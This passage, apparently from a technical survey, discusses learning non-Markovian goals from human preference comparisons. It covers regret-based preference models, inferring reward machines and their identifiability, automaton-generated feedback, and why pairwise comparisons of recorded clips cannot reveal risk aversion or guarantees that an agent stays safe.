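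Researchers have proposed other models of how people compare histories. One assumes people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. Another uses a weighted sum of rewards that can depend on the past. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead changes how researchers elicit preferences, so that answers fit the chosen model better. This may reduce errors, but it can't make a sum of Markov rewards represent the courier's goal.

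Learning an arbitrary utility function over histories from comparisons is impractical without further assumptions. Even finding the best of $10^{20}$ histories takes at least $10^{20}-1$ comparisons, because every other history has to lose at least once. Neural networks can need far fewer because they generalize between similar histories. A network that reads a whole response can represent goals that depend on the order of events, but it isn't guaranteed to generalize correctly to unusual responses.

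Reward machines need far less data in principle, but an algorithm has to find the right machine. With four machine states and two events, there are $4^8=65{,}536$ possible update rules, and with ten of each there are $10^{100}$. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls constructing such automata a critical challenge and says several methods turn it into a more computationally demanding problem. The smallest machine that fits also isn't always the right one if the agent observes only part of its environment.

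Researchers have recently tried to infer reward machines from several kinds of data, in papers such as *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) and *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025). Topper and colleagues (2024) infer them from expert behaviour. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), their method does not guarantee identifiability, so even unlimited data might not single out the right machine. The same paper describes a method by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that allows for uncertain event labels.

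*RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton instead of human feedback to generate the comparisons. This can help an agent learn a task that depends on the past, but the automaton must already encode the task, so the method can't be used to learn what people want.

Some goals can't be learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded histories, however many pairs people judge. An increasing concave utility ranks individual histories in the same order as the return, so error-free comparisons can't reveal an aversion to risk. People would have to choose between gambles to reveal it, and compare batches of runs to express a preference for even coverage across runs. Recorded clips also can't show that an agent will always stay safe, and they may not show whether it met a modal goal. For these goals, researchers have to change both what they ask people and the model they fit to the answers.
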